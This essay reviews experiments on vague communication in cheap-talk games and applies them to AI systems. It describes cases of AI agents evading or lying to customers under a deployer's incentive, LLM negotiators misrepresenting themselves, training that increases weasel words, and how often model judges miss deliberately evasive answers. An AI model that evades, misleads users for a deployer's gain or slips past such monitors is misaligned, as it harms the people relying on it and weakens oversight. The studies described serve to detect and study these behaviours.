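*Communication-Enhancing Vagueness* (Wood, 2022) reports the experiment closest to Crawford and Sobel's model. The 42 subjects, all Clemson University students, took turns as speaker and listener. The state was a whole number from 1 to 5. The listener earned most by choosing the state, and the speaker earned most if the listener chose a number 2 higher. Each lost 25 cents if the choice missed their ideal by 1 and 57 cents if it missed by 2. With this much bias, babbling is the only equilibrium, whatever messages are available.

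In the basic version the speaker had to name one number. In the richer version she could also say "1, 2 or 3", "2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4 or 5", and 45% of messages took one of these forms.

| | One number only | Ranges allowed too |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that were "5" | 51% | 34% |
| Average state when the message was "5" | 3.28 | 3.58 |
| Average state when the message was "4" | 2.53 | 3.36 |
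| Average distance between message and state | 1.52 | 1.22 |
| Average distance between message and listener's choice | 1.30 | 0.98 |

Speakers overcommunicated in both versions, as subjects in cheap talk experiments usually do. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that overcommunication persists when subjects write their own messages, which suggests that it isn't just an artifact of making people choose from a short list of numbers. Free text also made outcomes more efficient, and speakers gained more from it than listeners did.

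Wood attributes the effect of the ranges partly to a moderate dislike of lying. Suppose the state is 1 and the speaker expects the listener to believe her. Saying "3" gets her exactly what she wants. Saying "1" loses her 57 cents, while saying "1, 2 or 3" leads the listener to choose 2 and loses her only 25 cents. If she would give up to 42 cents to avoid a lie, she says "3" when she has to name one number and "1, 2 or 3" when she can give a range. Wood estimates that about 27% of the subjects were like this. When ranges are allowed, these subjects stop telling precise lies, so the remaining precise messages become more accurate.

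The other part of the explanation is limited reasoning. In Wood's model, some listeners believe whatever they hear, some speakers exaggerate because they expect to meet such listeners, some listeners discount messages because they expect exaggeration, and so on. Adding the ranges made this harder to think through, and the estimated average number of reasoning steps fell from 3.6 to 2.7.

Wood then changed one part of the fitted model at a time. Adding only the new messages accounted for about half of the improvement in speakers' accuracy, but it would have made listeners slightly more skeptical. Most of their extra trust came from reasoning less deeply. Honesty had a smaller effect than either the new messages or the limits on reasoning.

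A message can be closer to the truth without being more informative. In the basic version, a listener who heard "4" should have expected a state of about 2.5, below the average of 3. A listener who knew this could have learned as much from "4" as from its more accurate use in the richer version. "5" did become more informative, since the average state behind it moved further from 3. But listeners still chose a number about 0.2 too high after hearing "5".

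The figures for the richer version also include a third condition, in which half the time the speaker knew only a range. Wood combined the two conditions because subjects behaved almost identically in them, but some of the range messages may just have reported accurately what the speaker knew.

The benefit of vague messages also seems to depend on speakers being free to lie, since vague messages can then replace lies. Wood notes that the result reverses in disclosure games, where speakers can withhold information but cannot say anything false. In those games, speakers used vague messages to mislead naive listeners, who learned more when speakers had to be precise.

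### Hiding who gets more

Two listeners can also have conflicting interests with each other. Agranov and Schotter (2012), in *Ignorance is bliss*, asked pairs of players to choose between meeting at the Empire State Building and at the less famous AXA building. They earned nothing if they failed to meet. A number x set the payoffs:

| x | Both at the Empire State Building | Both at the AXA building |
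|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 8 | 8, 5 |
| 2 | 9, 9 | 9, 9 |
| 3 | 13, 10 | 10, 13 |

The number could also be 4, in which case the pair did best by going to different buildings, so an announcer who said nothing would withhold information they needed. The announcer's goal was to maximize the pair's total payoff. A total of 279 subjects took part, and a computer made the announcements in most sessions.

When the computer announced the exact value of x, the players met at the Empire State Building 81% of the time if x was 2, but only 33% of the time if x was 1 and 41% if x was 3. They could have met there just as easily in every case. Knowing that one of them would get more seems to have stopped them from relying on the obvious meeting place.

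When the computer announced only "x is 1, 2 or 3", meeting at either building was worth an average of 9 tokens to each player. The players met 72% of the time, and 80% in the last five rounds. When the computer announced the exact number, they met about 60% of the time on average across the same three numbers. At these rates, the coarse announcement raised a pair's combined earnings from about 11 tokens a round to about 13.

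Agranov and Schotter also tested whether uncertainty alone helped. They replaced the value 2 with 1.5, so that the players' average payoffs at the Empire State Building became 8.3 and 8.8. The less precise announcement then no longer helped, which suggests that it had helped before by making the payoffs look equal.

Many human announcers discovered the same strategy. Of those who could name only one number, 40% hid which of the three it was, for example by using the same number for all three. Of those who could name several, 58% did.

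This is good evidence that less precise information can help people whose interests differ. But it supports a different theory from Crawford and Sobel's, because the announcer has no reason to mislead anyone. The benefit also depends on how people react to unequal payoffs. Two players who cared only about their own earnings could have agreed on the Empire State Building whatever the announcer said.

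### Do words without sharp boundaries help?

In another part of the experiment, the computer said "x is low" for 1, 2 and 3 and "x is high" for 4. The players knew that it was following a fixed rule but had to work out what the rule was. Agranov and Schotter found that "low" never did better than "x is 1, 2 or 3", and did about as well only in the last five rounds. By then the players had learned which numbers "low" covered, so the word had become as precise as the range.

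Serra-Garcia and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Agranov and Schotter with a similar result. Vague words worked about as well as ranges when there were few of them, but efficiency fell when there were many. Green and van Deemter's experiments on vague descriptions suggest something similar.

These results count against the idea that blurred boundaries are useful in themselves, but they don't test the models of noisy language. To test whether possible misunderstanding makes a biased speaker more honest, an experiment would need messages that sometimes reach the listener altered. To test Blume and Board's prediction that the speaker becomes vaguer as her bias grows, it would need speakers with different biases. Neither Serra-Garcia and colleagues nor Wood used such messages or varied the speaker's bias. Wood's third condition blurred what the speaker knew, but the listener still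 received exactly the message she sent.

An experiment in *Vagueness, Ambiguity, and the Cost of Mutual Understanding* comes closer, because it concerns messages that people understand differently. Some groups do better if their members don't all do the same thing. For example, if drivers hear that a road is "fairly busy", some will avoid it and others won't, whereas an exact figure might send them all the same way. In the experiment, people used vague messages more often when this benefited the group. However, the benefit came from differences between listeners, while in the noise models it comes from one listener's doubt about what the speaker meant.

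## What does this imply for hedged or imprecise reports by AI systems?

Suppose an airline cancels a flight, and a passenger asks the airline's AI agent how much compensation she can claim. The agent replies, "That depends on several factors." It may have no better answer. But the airline would rather not pay, so the agent may also be like Crawford and Sobel's biased speaker, who has information the listener lacks and a reason not to share all of it.

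These AI systems run on language models, programs that learn to write answers from huge amounts of text. Most theories of vague language were meant for people, so applying them to language models is an inference. Whether that inference holds also depends on why an answer is imprecise.

### Four reasons for an imprecise answer

The agent's reply could reflect honest uncertainty about which rule covers the flight. It could be a coarse answer, like "between 200 and 600 euros", from an agent that would give the exact figure if asked. It could be random variation, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the same agent might have said "400 euros" on another run. Or it could be evasion, if the agent is withholding the figure because the airline would have to pay.

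| Reason for the imprecision | What the theories predict | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Honest uncertainty | Answers get vaguer as the evidence gets weaker, no matter who gains | See whether hedged answers are wrong more often, and whether supplying the missing facts removes the hedge |
| Coarse answer | Ranges depend on what the listener needs if interests agree, and widen as a conflict grows | Ask for the exact figure, then change the speaker's incentive |
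| Random variation | Wording changes from run to run without favoring anybody | Ask the same question many times |
| Evasion | Answers are exact about welcome facts and vague about unwelcome ones | Keep the facts the same and change who gains from them |

The prediction about honest uncertainty follows from Égré and colleagues' account of "around", and the prediction about widening ranges follows from Crawford and Sobel. The prediction about evasion draws on Serra-Garcia and colleagues' experiment, in which most leaders announced good news precisely and many were vague about worse news. Blume and Board's results suggest that evasion usually increases with bias.

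Changing who gains from the answer is probably the most useful check, because it can separate evasion from ignorance. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests this with 112 customer-service cases. A neutral question first establishes that the agent knows what the customer is entitled to. The test then adds an incentive to deny the claim and checks for false statements. A tester could use the same design to check for vague answers instead, but would have to repeat both steps, since an agent might answer the neutral question correctly by luck.

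A hedge can also mislead when nobody gains from it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates misleading behavior that serves a goal from misleading behavior that doesn't need one, and it puts hedging that understates uncertainty in the second group. For example, "this may be slightly off" understates the uncertainty if the answer is a pure guess.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) provides some evidence on how language models negotiate with private information. Buyers of one type posed as the other in 4.0% of their messages on average, and buyers of the other type did so in 1.4%. They hinted truthfully at their own type much more often, in 21.0% and 30.8% of messages. In this, the models resemble the human subjects who preferred vague messages to lies. But another language model assigned these labels, and nobody validated them against human judgments, so the figures are only a rough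 guide.

### Eight language models as biased speakers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the speaker in Crawford and Sobel's game. They gave each model a state between 0 and 1, its bias and the payoff rule, and the model then wrote a short message. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. They told the model to maximize its own payoff in some prompts, told it that honesty was important in others, and did neither in the rest.

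The first four models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The eight models sent 39,569 messages in total. Newer models have since come out and may behave differently.

The listener was a statistical program. It learned from a model's other messages which states each kind of message tended to go with, then chose the average state for the message it received. The researchers measured information by dividing the range into 20 equal slices and calculating how much a message revealed about which slice contained the state. A score of 1 means the message identified the slice, and 0 means it revealed nothing.

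The table compares the models against the most informative equilibrium. It leaves out the information scores of Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. The equilibrium losses follow from the interval formulas given earlier.

| Bias | Information, models | Information, equilibrium | Speaker's loss, models (median) | Speaker's loss, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
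| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.0075 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0163 | 0.0496 |

The models mostly reported the sum of the state and the bias, and did not use intervals. With a state of 0.4 and a bias of 0.12, a typical message would be "0.52". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to be honest or to maximize their payoff made hardly any difference. With no bias, they reported the state exactly.

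Human speakers in such experiments also reveal more than they would in equilibrium, but these models revealed much more than humans do. Their reports were still not quite honest, because "0.52" is false when the true value is 0.4. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's terms, the models lied but did not deceive a listener who knew how much they exaggerated.

### Could the models have used intervals?

In another set of prompts, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models that the equilibrium consists of intervals, and how many. They then checked whether each message stated one of the correct intervals and whether that interval contained the state.

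Gemini 3.5 Flash did this in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did it in 20% to 64%. The four models without reasoning almost never did.

The reasoning models may have reproduced the formula from their training data, which very likely includes it because it is standard. In a further test, the researchers overstated the number of intervals by two in the prompt, and no equilibrium has that many. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated a correct interval in 9% to 35% of its messages, so it was not just following the number in the prompt. The other models stated a correct interval at most 2% of the time. GPT-5.5 mostly used the false number and wrote labels such as "Interval 9".

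The first analysis missed most of this because the program that stood in for the listener used only the first number in each message. It read "Interval 7" as 7 and "the state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51. As a result, GPT-5.5 appeared to be using two intervals at a bias of 0.01, when 80% of its messages stated one of the correct seven. The researchers found the mistake by checking the messages directly. Anyone who measures vagueness with software could make a similar mistake.

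### Why vagueness did not pay

The listener in this experiment was a program that adapted to whatever the speaker, a language model, did. If the model always reported 0.52 when the state was 0.4, the program learned to choose 0.4. With a bias of 0.12, the model lost 0.12², or 0.0144. If the model had used the two equilibrium intervals, the program would have chosen their midpoints and the model would have lost 0.0496 on average. Less precise messages could only add to the model's average loss. When the researchers told the models how many intervals to use, the models' losses rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

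Full revelation is still not an equilibrium, because a speaker who knew how much the listener would subtract could exaggerate by more. But the program worked out its responses from the messages, so if a model had consistently exaggerated more, the program would only have subtracted more.

Adding the bias is also the best strategy against a listener who believes every number, because that listener would choose 0.52, which is what the speaker wants. So the messages are consistent with both revealing the state and fooling a gullible listener. Even the gullible listener would have lost at most 0.0144 on average from this small, regular exaggeration, compared with 0.0352 from the coarse messages in the best equilibrium.

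Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness helped them. It would help, for example, if the listener ignored exact figures from a biased speaker and chose 0.5, but believed the statements "below 0.26" and "above 0.26". With a bias of 0.12, the speaker would then do better in three quarters of all states by truthfully making one of those statements than by giving an exact figure. A model that still gave exact figures to this listener would show a much stronger tendency to be precise. The experiment also delivered every message unaltered, so it didn't test whether noise makes a model more honest.

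### Do hedges show when a model is wrong?

If a model hedges because it is uncertain, its hedged answers should be wrong more often than its other answers. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested this with 142 factual questions on five open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Two raters looked for hedges such as "I think" or "might" in the models' ordinary answers. Nobody asked the models how confident they were.

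The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. A hedge was therefore a reason for caution, but unhedged answers were still wrong too often to deserve much trust.

The researchers summarize this with a measure called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random, and guess that the one with the less certain wording is wrong. If both sound equally certain, toss a coin. AUROC is the probability of guessing correctly, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If one only distinguishes hedged from unhedged answers, the calculation is:

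- The wrong answer has a hedge and the right one doesn't: 0.247 × 0.889 = 0.22.
- Both have a hedge or neither does: 0.70, and the coin is right half the time, which adds 0.35.
- The total is 0.57.

The raters actually used three levels of certainty, which gave an AUROC of 0.56.

Some features of the study may make hedges look rarer or less useful than they are. The raters counted answers with only words like "likely" and "generally" as unhedged, so some "unhedged" answers contained a mild warning. The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging, and the reasoning models ran on their lowest reasoning setting. The share of wrong answers without a hedge also varied by model, from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

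Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a crucial detail missing. For instance, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%. Only 27 of these 471 answers mentioned that something was missing or said what the model had assumed. 27% of wrong answers included a hedge, compared with 22% when the question was complete, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

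These prompts gave the models no reason to mislead anyone, so the missing hedges are not evidence of a strategy. Because the study compares wording with accuracy, it can't show whether the models had doubts they failed to express or had no doubts. Either way, a reader could learn little from the models' ordinary wording about which answers to check.

### Why guess instead of saying "I don't know"?

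In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame hallucinations on the way developers grade models. They asked a model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer read like a fact, and only repeating the question showed that the model was guessing. Random variation between answers can therefore reveal uncertainty that the wording hides.

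Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of a date scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it says it doesn't know. "Sometime in autumn" would be true in Kalai's case, but it would earn nothing on a test that wanted the exact date. So this grading discourages coarse answers as well as honest uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

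They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering:

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1

At 95% it would expect to gain half a point. Answering pays only when the model's confidence is above 90%.

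Human experts avoid saying "I don't know" too, and *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) attributes this to the experts' concern for their reputations. In the paper's model, some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Good experts know the answers to all the other questions, and bad experts know none of them.

Suppose half of the experts are good and half of the questions are answerable. If everyone who lacks an answer admits it, the probability that such a person is a good expert is

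(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/3

When an expert guesses correctly, the manager assumes they knew the answer and concludes that they are certainly good. A wrong guess shows only that the expert didn't know. It doesn't prove the expert is bad, because a good expert facing an unanswerable question has the same reasons to guess as a bad one. The expert's reputation after a wrong guess stays at 1/3, no lower than after "I don't know", so guessing can only help, even though the manager checks every answer.

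Checking whether the question was answerable works better. Only good experts recognize an unanswerable question. If the manager will find out that a question had no answer, a good expert can safely admit ignorance, and anyone who answered it looks like a bad expert. Bad experts may still guess, but Backus and Little show that this check can make experts willing to say "I don't know", provided that the manager also checks the answers or the experts care a little about the resulting decision.

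For language models, this suggests including questions that the graders know to be unanswerable and penalizing any answer to them, even one that is correct by luck. Sadi and colleagues came close to this with their incomplete questions, but they counted lucky guesses as correct. The comparison with experts is only an analogy, since a model has no reputation of its own to protect, though training toward a test score may have a similar effect.

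Other parts of training may encourage the wrong kind of vagueness. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), this training increased the use of weasel words by about 27% on one set of prompts and by about 10% on two others, and users' satisfaction also rose. A model could therefore learn, without any plan to deceive, to leave out useful hedges on factual tests and to add empty ones when a person is judging the answer.

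### Can another model spot evasive wording?

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) use "strategic vagueness" for answers that rely on phrases like "it depends" and "many factors could be involved" to avoid any claim that could turn out false. They set up small models to answer this way about certain topics, such as AI, and normally about everything else. They then asked other models to pick out the evasive answers, which made up half of the total.

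| Model acting as judge | Evasive answers missed when told what to look for | Evasive answers missed when asked about manipulation in general | Normal answers flagged when asked about manipulation in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 96% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | over 99% | 0% |
| o3 | 51% | 100% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 12% | 12% | 29% |

Claude Opus 4 did best at finding evasive answers, but its false alarms would be a serious problem if such answers were rare. If 100 out of 10,000 answers were evasive, it would flag about 88 of them when asked about manipulation in general, but it would also flag about 2,850 normal answers, so only 3% of its warnings would be correct. If it were told what to look for, it would flag the same 88 and only about 48 normal answers. The figure of 48 is uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm in the experiment.

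It is unsurprising that judges looking for manipulation missed so much vagueness, because "many factors could be involved" is often a reasonable thing to say. The people who checked a sample of the answers also agreed with each other less about vagueness than about eight of the other nine kinds of manipulation in the study, although their majority verdict was right for all 40 answers in the sample.

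The researchers knew which answers were evasive because they had produced them on purpose. Outside the laboratory, a judge who sees only the text can't tell whether the model had a better answer to give. To show that the airline's agent was evading the question, one would therefore have to find evasive wording and also ask the agent the same question when the airline had nothing to lose.

### When the listener is a language model

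Language models also have to interpret vague words that people have written. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, worry that models settle on a single meaning where several are legitimate. In 2023, for example, a school district in Iowa had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue. People usually decide what such a phrase covers through procedures that others can question or appeal. But a model applies its interpretation to many cases at once, and users may take the result as final.

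They don't measure how often this happens, and they accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. The listener in the speaker-listener game also has to choose a single action. The harm comes from discarding the message's uncertainty. Van Deemter's Emperor found the thief sooner when he treated some eunuchs as borderline. A model that turned the witness's word into a sharp cutoff would lose that advantage.

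The benefit of noise depends on the listener treating a low message as a possible error. If a language model made a similar mistake and took such messages at face value, the speaker would go back to exaggerating. This is an inference from the noise model, not a finding about language models.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also point out that a vague term can let people with different goals work together, and that defining it precisely can break up their coalition. Agranov and Schotter's players similarly coordinated better when they didn't know which of them would get more. So a model that tries to help by explaining what a vague agreement really means could do harm, even if its reading is reasonable.

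### Should AI systems have to be precise?

The strongest reason to demand precise reports is that people can check them, which they can't do with a claim like "that depends on several factors". Crawford and Sobel's speaker has to be coarse because nobody can verify what she says, but developers can often compare a model's claims with the facts and retrain it if they are false. With a bias of 0.12, a speaker whom the listener believes can gain at most 0.0144 from a lie. If a developer checks one report in twenty, any penalty above 0.288 for a false one outweighs that gain. The listener could then have exact reports instead of two coarse messages. This calculation extends the cheap talk model and assumes that the developer can find out the truth.

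However, a model that has to give an exact figure will sometimes have to make one up. It would be better to demand a precise account of its uncertainty, such as a range with a probability. The main argument for saying "around" instead was that it takes less effort than the longer sentence. That argument is weaker for a language model, which can write long sentences with little effort, though people still have to read them. The probabilities would also have to be accurate, and they may not be, because the link between hedges and errors is weak.

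Penalties for false statements can be too literal as well. A rounded figure may be literally false but mislead nobody. Bertomeu and Cheynel found that a speaker penalized only for departing from the prescribed words passes on all of the error in those words. If the penalty instead applies to statements that are both untrue and misleading, she passes on half of it. This suggests checking whether each sentence an AI system writes is true and also what readers came to believe, though their beliefs are harder to check.

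Some AI systems should also withhold information from some people. An agent that negotiates for a buyer would serve her badly if it told the seller the most she would pay. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training agents to choose what to disclose on behalf of the person they represent. The training takes truthful communication as its baseline and leaves out cases where the law requires disclosure. The buyer could reasonably demand precise reports from her own agent and expect it to tell the seller less.

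The case for deliberately adding noise to a model's reports is much weaker, because choosing the right amount requires knowing roughly how large the bias is. An error rate of 10% is ideal for a bias of 0.25 but harmful for a bias of 0.1. If the model and the user want the same thing, any noise is harmful. Hasani Balyani and colleagues stated the bias in the prompt, but users of a shopping assistant aren't told how large its bias is.

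The noise must also be outside the speaker's control. A language model's random choice of words probably doesn't qualify, because training can make a favored word almost certain. Users can also ask the same question again and compare the answers, which is like adding the second pigeon that ruined Myerson's example. A separate program could garble some of the messages after the model writes them, but a developer who can install one can usually do something better, such as checking the reports or retraining the model. Even a fixed rule that let the model choose any action up to a set limit would help the listener more than noise does.

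The remaining cases are those where the bias is large and nobody can check the reports, retrain the model or commit to a rule in advance. If the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2, some noise is better than none at almost any error rate, so a rough estimate of the bias would be enough. A user who depends on another company's model might be in this position, but would need someone other than that company to add the noise.
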